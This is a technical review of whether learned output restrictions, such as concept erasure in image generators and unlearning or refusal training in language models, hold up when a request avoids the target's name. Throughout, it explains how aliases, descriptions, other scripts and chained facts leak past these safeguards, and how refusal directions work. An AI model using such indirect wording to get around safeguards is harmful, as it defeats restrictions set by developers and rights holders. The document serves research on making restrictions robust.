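# Do learned output restrictions generalize from named requests to indirect descriptions?

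## What a learned output restriction is, and the ways a request can avoid the name

Concept erasure is a family of methods for changing an image generator so that it no longer draws a chosen object, person, style or logo. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tests five such methods. In one example, after "dog" is erased, the generator draws no dog for the prompt "An image of a dog", but it draws dogs again when the prompt describes "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail" that is eager for a game or a walk.

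Language models show something similar. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, trained models to forget a set of facts in one language and found that the models could still recall many of them when asked in another. Developers may want a model to withhold something because, for example, a studio owns a character or a person has asked for their private data to be deleted. They usually identify it by name, but users can ask for it without using that name.

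An *output restriction* is a change to a model or system meant to stop it from producing one specified kind of output, called the *target*. A restriction is *learned* when training or editing has put it into the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. Developers can also leave the weights alone and add an instruction or a filter around the model, but these restrictions behave differently from learned ones.

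### How a prompt turns into a picture or an answer

Models compute with numbers, so text has to become numbers first. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that stands for a piece of text. Training arranges these lists so that texts with similar uses get similar lists, and "plumber" ends up nearer to "wrench" than to "sonata". The usual yardstick is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

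which equals 1 when two lists point the same way and sits near 0 when they have little to do with each other. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, used this measure to hunt for words that call up a copyrighted character without naming it. They ranked candidate words by how closely each word's embedding matched the embedding of the character's name.

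A *text-conditioned image generator* produces a picture from a written prompt. In the common diffusion design, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a picture remains. At each step, cross-attention layers match parts of the emerging picture against the embeddings of the prompt, and the matching words shape those parts. The word "dog" influences the image through these layers, and many erasure methods intervene there.

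*Activations* are the numbers a model computes in its inner layers as it processes an input. Unlike weights, they change from one request to the next. Since activations are also lists of numbers, researchers can look for directions among them. A *refusal direction* is a direction in a model's activations that separates requests it declines from requests it answers. A simple way to find it is to average the activations over each group of requests and subtract one average from the other.

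### Restrictions in the weights, and restrictions around them

*Refusal training* teaches a model to decline certain requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional form at OpenAI as training the model to either comply fully or refuse outright, with a training signal based on what the user seems to want. The paper's replacement is also a learned restriction, but its training signal is based on what the model wrote. It multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so an answer that clearly breaks the policy gets a score of zero however useful it is.

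*Unlearning* changes a trained language model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word for this meaning, and they measure success against a model retrained from scratch on the rest of the training data. They object, with some justification, that researchers also use the word for lowering the probability of particular strings, scrambling the model's internal representations, overwriting one fact with another, and training the model to reply "I don't know". Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, similarly distinguish removing information from a model from suppressing it in the outputs, and they find that most unlearning methods for generative AI suppress it.

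*Concept erasure* often works by redirecting the concept's name. Three of the methods that Wei and colleagues tested change the cross-attention weights so that "cat" leads to a blank, to "animal", or to "sky", depending on the method.

Other restrictions don't change the model's weights. *Activation steering* adds a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the model's activations as it runs. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024) tested a version in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* that first compares a question's activations with a "concept vector" for a topic such as rivers. If the two are similar enough, the system adds a refusal vector and the model declines.

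*Instructions* go into the prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a recent example. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models put more and more goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) relays the company's explanation, which traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality setting. OpenAI then wrote a prohibition into the standing instructions for GPT-5.5 in its coding agent Codex, so the restriction, unlike the habit, was not learned. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the prohibition also covers raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

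*Filters* check what goes into a model or what comes out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a policy check before the request reaches the generator, a check on all text and images that enter the generator, and a check on the finished picture before the user sees it. Some systems rewrite the prompt instead of blocking it, or add a "negative prompt" that lists things for the generator to avoid, such as a red hat.

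Findings about one of these don't hold for the rest, partly because the goals differ. A model trained to refuse every question about an invented author does very well on a test that counts failures to answer. It does badly as a case of unlearning, because a model that had never seen the author's profile would guess rather than refuse, and some guesses would be partly right. Deleting data, meanwhile, does not necessarily suppress any output. Bogen and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, an image generator that can produce images resembling Mickey Mouse even though its training data held no copyrighted pictures of him, only personal photographs in which he happens to appear.

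The kinds also differ when researchers give them the same job. Vasisht and colleagues made models abstain (that is, decline to answer) on harmless topics such as rivers, then asked about narrower cases such as the Nile. On Gemma-2 9B, a small open model from Google, a plain instruction and fine-tuning on example refusals looked equally good on the topic itself:

| Method | Declined, on the topic | Declined, on narrower cases | Answered, on similar or broader topics |
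|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 90.1% | 50.2% | 91.6% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 90.4% | 84.8% | 58.9% |

A test of the topic alone would have rated fine-tuning and the plain instruction as equal. The comparison is not quite even, though, because the fine-tuning data included questions about narrower cases, while the plain instruction came with no examples. We also can't safely assume that results transfer from one case of refusal training to another. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), reports that researchers disagree about whether a model trained to abstain in one domain will do so in others.

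### From the name to a chain of facts

A *named request* contains the target's usual name. An *indirect request* picks out the target without it, and can stand closer to the name or further away. For Mario, Nintendo's cartoon plumber, the order runs roughly like this:

| Kind of request | Example |
|---|---|
| Name | "Mario" |
| Alias | "Jumpman", an early name for him |
| Short description | "videogame, plumber" |
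| Long description | some sixty words on a stout man with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls |
| Descendant | "Luigi", if the target is video-game plumbers in general |
| Related concept | "race day in the Mushroom Kingdom" |
| Chain of facts | "the brother of the hero of *Luigi's Mansion*" |
| Other language or script | "マリオ" |

A *descendant* is a narrower case of a restricted concept, such as the Nile for the concept "rivers". A single character has hardly any descendants, so the restricted concept has to be broader than one character for Luigi to count as a descendant.

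When facts are chained together, somebody has to decide how much the target includes, and no experiment can settle that. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France. Should it also avoid stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? Until somebody decides, we can't say whether such a statement counts as a failure.

Language and script fit the ordering least well. A user can put an alias or a long description into Hindi as easily as a name, so language and script form a second dimension. Script can matter even within one language. Skow and colleagues trained a model to forget facts using Hindi questions in Roman letters, but the model still gave the answers when the same questions were in native Hindi script.

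Requests further from a character's name are not necessarily less likely to produce the character. He et al. tested fifty popular characters on an unrestricted generator, Playground v2.5. Names produced about 60% of the characters and sixty-word descriptions about 48%. Twenty well-chosen keywords did better than the descriptions, and for Mario, "videogame, plumber" was enough. An indirect request can therefore be quite strong, or it can fail for reasons unrelated to any restriction, and a test has to distinguish these cases.

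### Generalization, specificity and residual access

The *generalization* of an output restriction is how far it extends to requests for the same target that were not used to create it. Its *specificity* is how well it leaves other outputs unaffected, especially those similar to the target. For example, a restriction on Mario that generalizes prevents the prompt "videogame, plumber" from producing him, and if the restriction is also specific, the prompt still produces a different plumber.

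Vasisht and colleagues measure generalization and specificity as percentages. Their generalization score is the share of questions about a topic's descendants that the model declines. Their specificity score is the share of questions about its siblings and ancestors (oceans and bodies of water, if the topic is rivers) that the model does not decline. A high score on either one alone is easy to get. For example, a model that declines every question scores 100% on generalization but 0% on specificity.

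*Residual access* is the share of the original ability to produce the target that remains after restriction, measured on the same requests. The formula comes from Skow and colleagues:

R = (restricted − reference) / (original − reference)

Each term is a score for one model on one set of requests. Skow and colleagues use the average probability that the model gives to the correct answer; for an image generator, the share of pictures that show the target could be used. The reference score comes from a model that never learned the target, or is set to zero if no such model exists. R is 1 if the restriction has changed nothing, 0 if the restricted model performs like one that never learned the target, and below 0 if it performs worse than that.

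Here is an invented example. A generator draws the plumber in 90 of 100 pictures when the prompt names him, and in 60 of 100 when the prompt describes him. After erasure the counts are 9 and 33. A reference generator, which has never had the plumber in its training data, scores 0 and 6. (It gets the 6 because a prompt that asks for a moustache, a red cap and blue overalls will now and then produce a lookalike by itself.) Then

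R(name) = (9 − 0) / (90 − 0) = 0.1

R(description) = (33 − 6) / (60 − 6) = 0.5

The erasure removed nine tenths of the access by name and half of the access by description. Without a reference generator, the second figure would be 33/60, or 0.55, which is slightly too high.

The original model's score matters even more than the reference. In EMMA's tests on celebrities, the unmodified generator already failed to show the right person in 92.5% of pictures made from long descriptions, so a miss after erasure is very little evidence that the erasure caused it. When the original and the reference score almost the same, R has almost nothing to measure and should not be treated as evidence.

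Good reference models are scarce. Skow and colleagues could build theirs because they had taught the models the facts in a short extra round of training, which they could repeat with the facts left out. Doing the same for a large commercial model would be expensive, and someone would still have to choose what to leave out. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a generator "without Spiderman" may still train on photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween, and there is no obvious answer.

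### Four explanations

Researchers agree that restrictions often weaken as requests move away from the name. They have several explanations for it, and more than one may be true, perhaps of different restrictions:

1. The restriction is tied to the name, so a request that leaves the name out never triggers it.
2. The restriction acts on the concept itself, and fails when the model does not recognize the concept in the request.
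3. The restriction reaches about as far as the examples in its training data, and stops where they stop.
4. No restriction that works through the request can cover every possible wording, so only a check on the output restricts the output.

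## First view: the restriction is tied to the name

On the first view, a generator trained to "forget" Mario can still draw him, because training cut the link from his name to the concept but left the concept intact. A prompt that reaches the concept without using the name therefore works much as it did before.

The best argument for this view is based on how the methods work. ESD and UCE, two standard methods from 2023, are still used as baselines for new ones, as in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026). Both use the name at identifiable steps and, in ordinary use, don't use a description at any step.

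### ESD trains against the name

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs no pictures, only a short text, usually the concept's name. A diffusion generator removes noise by first predicting it, with or without a prompt. The difference between the two predictions is the prompt's contribution.

Training uses two copies of the generator, one frozen and one that changes. Each round goes like this:

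1. The changing copy starts a picture with the name as its prompt and stops partway, at a noisy picture x.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in x twice, once with the name and once without a prompt.
3. The procedure takes the difference between those two predictions, multiplies it by a strength η, and subtracts it from the prediction without a prompt. The result is the training target.
4. The changing copy predicts the noise in x with the name as its prompt, and training adjusts its weights to bring this prediction closer to the target.

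In symbols, with "old" for the frozen copy and "new" for the changing one:

ε_new(x, name) ← ε_old(x) − η [ε_old(x, name) − ε_old(x)]

When η is 1, the usual setting, the target is as far from the unprompted prediction as the named prediction was, but in the opposite direction. The name "Van Gogh" therefore pushes the edited generator's picture away from what the name used to produce, rather than simply being ignored.

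Training uses the name in steps 1, 2 and 4 and uses no other prompt, so none of the 1,000 rounds includes a request for "a swirling night sky in thick blue and yellow paint". Training changes the generator's response to that request only if the generator uses some of the same weights for the request and the name.

How often a restriction is tied to the name depends on which weights the training changes. The ESD-x variant changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. Gandikota and colleagues found that ESD-x removed Van Gogh's style "specifically when his name is mentioned in the prompt" and barely disturbed other artists' styles. They recommend it for named artistic styles for this reason, so tying the restriction to the name is close to the design goal of ESD-x.

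Their user study has the same limit. Thirteen people looked at five real works by an artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that another image was by the same artist. Images from the unmodified generator averaged 3.21, and images from ESD-x averaged 1.12. The drop is large, but the prompts for those images named the artist, so the study didn't test requests that leave out the name.

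### UCE moves the name's embedding

In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues replaced the training rounds with a formula. Their method, UCE, calculates new weights in under a minute.

UCE edits two matrices in each cross-attention layer. One turns a text embedding into a "key", which determines where in the picture a word applies, and the other turns it into a "value", which determines what the word contributes there. *PIU* (2026) points out that the prompt influences the picture only through these keys and values. UCE leaves the rest of the generator unchanged, including all the layers that turn the values into a moustache or a brushstroke.

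To erase the style of the painter Kelly McKernan, UCE looks for a new matrix W that gives the embedding of her name the output that "art" used to have. It also has a list of embeddings whose outputs should stay the same. In symbols, W minimizes

Σ ‖W c − W_old c*‖² + Σ ‖W p − W_old p‖²

where c is a name to erase, c* is its substitute, and p is something to preserve. A further term, which *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes alongside these two, pulls gently toward leaving every other embedding's output as it was. (It also guarantees that the equation has a solution.)

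How far does such an edit reach? Take the simplest case: one erased name c, nothing on the preserve list, and a weight λ on the general term. A little algebra on the published solution gives the change in output for any other text embedding d:

W d − W_old d = (W_old c* − W_old c) × (c · d) / (‖c‖² + λ)

The bracket on the right is the shift from the name's old output to the substitute's. The fraction is the share of that shift that d receives. If d is the name itself and λ is small, the fraction is nearly 1, and "Kelly McKernan" now gives almost the same output as "art". If d is at right angles to c, the fraction is 0 and the edit doesn't change d's output. A description whose embedding has the same length as the name's and a cosine similarity of 0.2 to it gets about a fifth of the shift.

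The preserve list can shrink this further. Suppose a developer erases "Mario" but preserves "plumber" and "moustache" so that the generator can still draw those. A description of Mario built from those words then consists largely of terms that the formula preserves. In a real prompt, the text encoder lets neighbouring words influence one another's embeddings, so the description's embeddings could still move closer to the name's, but nothing in the method makes them do so.

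More precisely, the algebra shows that the edit is tied to the name's *embedding* rather than its letters. An alias that the text encoder places close to the name will therefore also receive most of the edit, while a description in other words may receive very little of it.

How far an erasure reaches therefore depends partly on the component that reads the text. In *EAR*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted ESD to Janus-Pro, an image generator built on a language model that produces pictures piece by piece. After they erased one word, a near-synonym still produced the concept. They suggest that language models separate such words more finely than the text encoders in diffusion generators do, and conclude that a single word cannot stand for a whole concept. However, their adapted ESD also damaged the pictures, so some of the failure may come from the poor fit between method and model.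 UCE applies only to generators with linear cross-attention projections, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026).

One benefit of the narrow reach is specificity. Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase ten kinds of object, one at a time, and checked the pictures with a classifier. It recognized the erased object in 78.2% of pictures before the edit and 2.6% after. Recognition of the other nine went from 78.2% to 79.8%, even though the preserve list was empty. An edit that spread easily from the French horn to descriptions of French horns might well have spread to other brass instruments.

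### The objection from layers that do not read the prompt

ESD's second variant, ESD-u, is the main difficulty for the first view. It leaves the cross-attention layers alone and changes the others, which don't take the prompt as an input. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of a car, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the word was present, while self-attention, which relates parts of the picture to each other, contributed in both cases. A change to the self-attention layers should therefore affect cars however the user asks for them.

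Learned restrictions do seem to extend beyond the name. Erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also removed some of the same features from pictures in other artists' styles, although the prompts for those pictures didn't name him. The first view is therefore wrong as a claim about all concept erasure.

Still, ESD-u uses the training target given above, in which the name is the only prompt. The generator learns to suppress the visual features that appear in pictures made for that name. Descriptions that evoke those features will work less well, but so will prompts for anything else that has them. In the ESD paper's test on the same ten kinds of object, ESD-u cut recognition of the erased object from 78.2% to 12.6%, and recognition of the other nine from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing "French horn" lowered recognition of the others to 49.4%. Erasing "church" mostly failed even when the prompt used the name (recognition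 fell from 73.8% to 54.2%), because the generator removed the crosses but kept drawing the building.

So ESD-u also affects requests that don't use the name, but this looks more like damage to shared visual features than a restriction on a concept. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) mainly uses ESD-x in its comparisons because ESD-u can badly degrade concepts that should remain.

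A smaller experiment in the ESD paper is harder to reconcile with this view because it used ESD-x. Gandikota and colleagues erased paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady" and "The metallic lacework giant of Paris", and then asked for the tower by name. The tower appeared in 79 of 100 pictures from the original generator and in an average of 38 after the erasures. They infer that the method responds to meaning rather than to particular words. They also report, without figures, that the reverse experiment (erasing the name, then asking by paraphrase) gave similar results.

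This rules out the simplest version of the first view, that only the exact string matters, but not the version about embeddings. All five paraphrases mention Paris, and a text encoder may well place them near "Eiffel Tower", in which case the edit should partly carry over. It did partly carry over, since nearly half of the access remained (38/79, or 0.48).

### Unlearning with the name in every question

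Language models that write text from left to right have no separate gateway for the prompt, so the argument has to run through the training data. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, describe how most unlearning methods work: training pushes the model away from a "forget set" while it tries to keep performance on a "retain set". For an invented author, the forget set might hold questions such as "What genre does Odile Marren write in?" In the simplest version, training lowers

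log p(answer | question that contains the name)

for each of them. The name is part of the condition every time. "What genre does the author of *The Glass Orchard* write in?" is a different condition, and no example lowers the probability of the answer there. The retain set has the same job as UCE's preserve list, and it can likewise hold the neighbouring material in place.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) gives some evidence of how a cut link shows up in a model's output. The paper treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object (an author, "wrote", a book). When its method steered a model away from the object, the model often kept the subject and the relation but supplied a plausible wrong object. The method steers the model as it runs, so it isn't a learned restriction, but we would expect the same pattern under the first view.

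Training may tie a restriction to more than the name. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open OLMo-2 models on simple facts and gave each type of fact its own grammatical pattern. The smallest instruction-tuned model then completed 93% of the facts in their usual pattern, but only 42% in a pattern that belonged to another type. It still completed 90% when key words were replaced with their antonyms, which destroyed the meaning but kept the grammar. The study trained models to answer rather than to withhold, but if restrictions behave in the same way, an unlearned fact could be tied to "What genre does … write in?" as well as to the author's name, and the first view would be too narrow.

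### Editing the words themselves

Suslik and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on the view more directly. A language model starts by looking up an embedding for each token (a word or part of a word) in a large table. The leading erasure methods edit later layers, where much of the recall of facts takes place, and skip the table. Suslik and colleagues suspected that this leaves a way in, and built a method called EMBER to close it:

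1. EMBER takes 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages about the concept and 300 from English Wikipedia at large. It breaks down the embeddings of all their tokens into shared components, each of which belongs to only a few tokens. "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand" might share one.
2. It selects the components that weigh more than twice as heavily on tokens found only in the concept sentences as on tokens found only in the general ones. A separate language model then checks that each component really concerns the concept.
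3. It subtracts the selected components from the embeddings of the concept's tokens. The rest of each embedding stays as it was.

They tried this on 18 concepts, including golf, Halloween and Harry Potter, with two small open models. The main test was a set of questions with four options each, so that guessing would score 25%. These are the results for Llama-3.1 8B when only the embeddings change:

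| Change to the concept's tokens | Correct, on the concept | Correct, on similar topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 92.4% |
| Random noise | 76.9% | 90.6% |
| Replaced by the average embedding | 69.6% | 88.4% |
| EMBER | 45.8% | 85.4% |

Residual access, measured relative to guessing, is (45.8 − 25) / (84.4 − 25), or 0.35, after EMBER and 0.87 after random noise on the same tokens. EMBER edited at most 174 tokens for any one concept, about 0.14% of the model's vocabulary, so much of the access to a concept seems to depend on a small number of words.

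Adding EMBER to methods that edit the later layers had uneven effects. On the smaller model, Gemma-2 2B, it lowered the multiple-choice score for one such method, RMU, from 43.4% to 29.9%. On Llama, where RMU had already reached 22.8%, it made almost no difference. When the models wrote their own answers, adding EMBER to RMU made the erasure slightly worse on both.

The clearest gain came in a test of relearning. After erasing a concept, Suslik and colleagues briefly trained the models on text about it that left out the answers to the test questions. Llama's accuracy recovered to 70% after RMU alone, 47% when EMBER had also edited the embeddings, and 35% when they combined EMBER with a related edit to the later layers. This fits their suspicion that the unedited embeddings had helped the model relearn the concept.

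This is good but imperfect evidence for the first view. The edited tokens include the concept's whole vocabulary, not just its name, and the scores don't separate questions that use the name from questions that avoid it. The edit also isn't tied to a specific string. After the combined method had erased Harry Potter from Gemma, the model could still describe Prince Harry, but when asked for the main character in Harry Potter, it requested more context.

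Suslik and colleagues state one limitation that the first view predicts, which is that editing English tokens would not suppress the concept when a request uses tokens from another language. This limitation would also fit the results for the model that lost its answers in romanized Hindi but kept them in Hindi script.

### The reversal curse

A deeper reason why language models treat names and descriptions differently may be that a model can learn a fact in only one direction.

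Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot get from B to A. They invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. Some facts always put the name first and others always put the description first. Then they asked in both directions:

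| Order in training | Correct, asked in the same order | Correct, asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

In the reverse direction, the model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. In a test on real people, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the child only 33% of the time when given the parent. That comparison is less controlled, since the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data.

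GPT-4 reversed a statement without trouble when the statement was in its prompt, so the models were not simply bad at logic. Berglund and colleagues tentatively suggest that training on "A is B" rewards the model for predicting B after A, so it may store information about B with A, but that nothing in that step rewards it for storing information about A with B.

Those results are from 2023, and later work has largely dealt with the reversal curse. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces it to word order in the training data and finds that it mostly disappears when a model is trained on both orders. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) removes it with a different change to the training data. The curse is therefore not a fixed limit of language models.

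Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words on either side of a fact. On the invented celebrities, this raised reverse accuracy from near zero to 86.4% in one type of model and 45.0% in another. Without training to predict the first item in a fact (the A in "A is B"), reverse accuracy fell back to 0%. More relevant here, the repaired models' activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't reliably distinguish true reversals from other pairs of facts. The models appeared to store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries rather than one concept. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated link remains possible.

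None of these experiments trained a model to withhold anything, so extending their results to output restrictions is an inference. If "name to fact" and "description to name" are separate entries, there is no particular reason to expect training that weakens the first to also weaken the second, or any direct route from the description to the fact. The closest support is an earlier finding, which Berglund and colleagues cite, that a technique for editing facts in language models changed them in one direction only.

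The reversal curse can't explain ESD or UCE, which edit image generators that work quite differently. Also, a description is often not a true reversal. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". Many plumbers have moustaches, so a model that doesn't connect "plumber with a moustache" to Mario may not be making a mistake.

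The inference also depends on how the model answers an indirect question. If it retrieves the fact directly from the description, a restriction on the name doesn't apply. But if it first identifies the person and then recalls the fact about them, it uses the restricted link, and the restriction could hold even though the request never mentions the name.

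## Second view: the restriction acts on the concept and fails when the concept goes unrecognized

On the second view, a model that reads about "a stout man with a bushy moustache and a red cap" may represent Mario internally, much as it does when it reads his name. A restriction that acts on this representation should then hold whether a request names Mario or describes him. If the description still produces Mario, then on this view the model didn't recognize him in it.

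"Recognize" has a narrow meaning here: the request activates the model's representation of the target. The model doesn't have to output the name.

### Do different wordings reach the same representation?

The clearest example is medical. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) split the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, into *features*, components that often respond to something a person can label, such as a word or a disease. One prompt described a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model's top answer was visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia. The prompt didn't contain the word "preeclampsia", but features that respond most strongly to that word still became active.

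When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the top answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis. This is consistent with the second view, because the description activated the concept and suppressing the concept changed the output, although nobody had used the name.

They also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three languages appeared to share parts of the computation. Of the 27 features in those parts, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 had much effect on the answer in all three. Features overlapped across languages most in the middle layers, and more in Haiku than in a smaller model.

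These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their method also traces an approximate copy of the model, though they checked the main results on the model itself. The examples therefore show that different wordings can converge on the same concept, but not how often this happens.

*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) tested more cases on three much smaller models, using descriptions of 200 everyday objects that omitted the objects' names. After each model read a description, its internal state resembled its state for the right name more than chance would predict, compared with ten other names. Copying the states from a description into a prompt that repeated the word "thing" in place of a description also raised the probability of the right name. However, the effect was weak when the study copied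 only one state from halfway through the model, and a third measure stayed near chance. In these models, information about the name may be spread across the description rather than concentrated at one point, which would make it harder to restrict.

### What a direction is, and what it means to depend on one

To act on a concept, researchers first have to find it in the activations. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, give the usual recipe:

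s = E[h | C = 1] − E[h | C = 0]

Here h stands for the activations at one layer and E for an average, while C is 1 for requests that involve the concept and 0 for those that don't. For a refusal direction, C is 1 for requests that the model declines.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers. Requests for Mario average (4, 1), and other requests average (0, 1). The difference is (4, 0), so the first number is the Mario direction. To remove the concept from a request, we scale s to length 1 and subtract the part of the activations that lies along it:

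h_new = h − (h · s) s

A request that names Mario might have activations of (4, 2), where the first number represents Mario and the second represents a moustache, cap and overalls. The restriction subtracts the Mario part, leaving (0, 2). A long description might have activations of (1, 6), because it activates the features strongly but Mario only weakly. The subtraction then leaves (0, 6). On the second view, leaks happen because the later layers can still use what remains to draw a man with those features who looks just like Mario.

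Gaintseva and colleagues prove that if the activations have a mean of zero and unit covariance, the subtraction is the smallest affine change (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that removes all linear correlation between the activations and the presence of the concept. The guarantee covers only linear traces of the concept and the kinds of request that went into the averages. They also note that developers can often fold the subtraction into the weights, which would turn steering into a learned restriction.

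The steering formula resembles the one for UCE, the method that edits how a generator responds to a name. In both, the size of the edit depends on a dot product. UCE computes it with the embedding of the name, while steering can compute it deeper in the model, where more layers may have made the representations of names and descriptions similar. Much of the disagreement between the first two views is therefore about whether those representations have become similar by the point where the restriction acts.

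A direction can accompany a behaviour without the model using it. Researchers say that a behaviour *depends on* a direction when changing the activations along it changes the behaviour. The direction is sufficient if adding it produces the behaviour where it was absent, and necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports both results for the refusal of harmful requests.

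Later work complicates the idea that refusal depends on a single direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared directions for eleven kinds of non-compliance, including replies to incomplete questions and to requests that assume the model has a body. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. But adding any of them made the model decline more requests of every kind, including ordinary ones. Their effects differed mainly in the style of the refusals.

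So the refusal directions seem to be different ways to adjust the same mechanism, and none of them specifies what to decline. For a model to decline requests for Mario but still answer questions about plumbing, some other part of it has to distinguish the two.

### Recognizing a request and declining it

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence for such a division of labour. They studied harmful requests, the usual subject of refusal training, and looked at the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn.

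The informative cases were harmless instructions that the model refused and harmful ones that it answered. At the end of the instruction, these cases clustered with others by whether they were harmful, but at the end of the prompt, they clustered by whether the model refused them. The first position gives a direction for harmfulness and the second gives one for refusal. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

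Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test that would distinguish them. They gave the model harmless requests, such as one about making a cake, and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally did not. The researchers infer that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of a request, while the refusal direction mostly produces refusals without changing that judgement.

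The inference about the refusal direction is less certain. A reader commented on the online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, that "No" is an answer, not a refusal to answer. The authors replied that the direction may work shallowly, by drawing out words that express refusal. If so, it would push the model towards "No" whatever its judgement, and it did turn "Certainly" into "No" in Zhao and colleagues' example of a harmful request. The objection doesn't apply to the result for the harmfulness direction, because that direction moved the answer away from the word that expresses refusal. *HARC* (2026) also reports the split between harmfulness and refusal in five model families.

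Lindsey and colleagues report that in Haiku, features for particular harmful subjects activate more general features for harmful requests, which lead to refusal. They hypothesize that the model learns the subjects from ordinary text and that later training connects them to refusal. By analogy, a learned restriction on Mario could be a new connection from the model's existing representation of Mario to its general mechanism for refusal. The restriction would then cover any request that activates the representation, even if training included no request like it.

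A harmless example from the same study shows that declining can depend on recognition. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replies that it can't find a record of him. Its "can't answer" features seem to be active by default, and features for familiar people, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. When the researchers activated the familiarity features for Batkin, the model made up an answer. Here the model declines when it doesn't recognize someone, whereas under a restriction on Mario it complies by default and so draws him if it fails to recognize him.

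Lindsey and colleagues also describe a request that Haiku would normally refuse. Haiku began to answer it, apparently because the relevant features became active only after its own output had spelled out the subject.

If recognition and refusal are separate steps, a restriction can fail at either one. Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes represent a request as harmful and still comply. The second view explains leaks in which recognition fails, but not these cases.

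### Snoopy under other names

Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026), in *SHIFT*, ran a more direct test of whether a restriction on a concept covers its aliases. Their method, SHIFT, steers an image generator's activations while it runs. It leaves the generator's weights alone, so it isn't a learned restriction, but it does act on a direction inside the model. For Snoopy, the cartoon beagle, it works like this:

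1. SHIFT takes 20 neutral prompts and makes a second version of each with Snoopy added. The average difference in activations between the two versions gives the Snoopy direction.
2. When a new prompt arrives, SHIFT compares its embedding with the embedding of "Snoopy". The steering grows with the cosine similarity, up to a cap at 0.15, and is zero if the similarity is negative.
3. A simple classifier checks the activations for signs of Snoopy and adjusts the strength again.
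4. SHIFT subtracts the direction, scaled by that strength, from the activations for the text.

For the alias test, Konovalova and colleagues kept the direction they had estimated from "Snoopy" and applied it unchanged to three aliases. They put each alias into 80 prompt templates and used one random seed, which fixes the noise that a picture starts from. The score below is a CLIP score, which measures how well the pictures match the text "Snoopy":

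| Request | Without SHIFT | With SHIFT |
|---|---|---|
| "Charlie Brown's dog" | 24.55 | 17.01 |
| "the Peanuts dog" | 25.43 | 16.68 |
| "Schulz's beagle character" | 22.40 | 14.15 |
| "Snoopy" | 28.01 | 14.38 |

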